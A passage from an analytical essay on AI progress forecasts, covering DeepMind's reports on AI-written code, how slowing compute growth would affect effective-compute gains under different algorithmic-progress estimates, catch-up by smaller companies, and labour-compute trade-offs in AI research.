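Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. DeepMind credited this to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

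About a month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or the two statements may refer to different kinds of gain. Even if AI writes most of a company's code, it may not speed up research much, because experiments or people's decisions may still hold the research up.

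### If compute growth slowed

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, argues that continuing to multiply spending on chips after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so compute would grow much more slowly from then on and AI progress would slow with it. The size of the slowdown depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

Suppose compute for the largest training runs has been growing fourfold a year and then stops growing, while methods continue to improve at the same rate. A thousandfold gain in effective compute would take this many years:

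| Yearly saving from better methods | Source of the rate | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, core learning methods only | 4.2 | 26 |
| 1.9-fold | Byrnes, GPT-2 and nanochat | 3.4 | 11 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, 2025 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The choice of estimate changes the forecast by only two years while compute is growing quickly, but by more than twenty once that growth stops. Compute has grown rapidly for ten years, so it is hard to tell from results alone which estimate is right.

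Ho, Denain and colleagues equate their trend of 0.55 units a year with the length of task a model can complete doubling about every five months. If compute stopped growing, 56% of the growth in effective compute would remain at the sixfold rate, so the doubling would take about nine months. At the threefold rate, it would take about eleven months.

These figures assume that better methods arrive as fast as before, which is doubtful. If much of the measured saving came from using transformers at ever larger scales, it would fade when the scale stopped growing. On Davidson's numbers, it would fall only modestly, from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year. If Byrnes is right, most of the measured saving in core learning methods would disappear, and further progress would depend mainly on better data, reasoning and undiscovered methods.

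At the catch-up estimate of 20-fold a year, a company with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could reach their present level in about a year and a half, compared with more than four years at threefold. Slower growth in compute would therefore let followers close much of the gap, but they would have fewer new models to imitate once the leaders slowed. A rapid catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast the leaders could improve on a fixed number of chips.

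Kaplan's account gives more reason to expect continued progress. If training a leading model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP, companies could make their training runs much larger even if nobody built another data center. A shortage of chips would affect experiments first.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate that halving a company's compute for experiments, while keeping its labour the same, would slow its progress by 27%. The company would need about 1.8 times as much labour to make up for the loss, which AI might well provide. If AI increased labour tenfold and compute stayed fixed, progress would be 3.5 times as fast. The formula assumes that extra labour can always replace some compute. If researchers had already tried every useful experiment their compute allowed, ten times as many ideas would help much less.

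The two explanations of the recent speed-up lead to different forecasts for Anthropic. By Tadepalli's figures, removing the extra compute for experiments would cut the speed-up from 1.9 to about 1.5. If AI's work alone accounts for METR's 80%, removing that compute would make little difference. If nostalgebraist is right, future progress depends on how much further companies can extend reasoning training, which also needs compute.

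DeepMind's October account implies a sharper slowdown for the company. DeepMind had credited its best recent result partly to extra compute, and it saw no significant acceleration from AI that might substitute for more chips.
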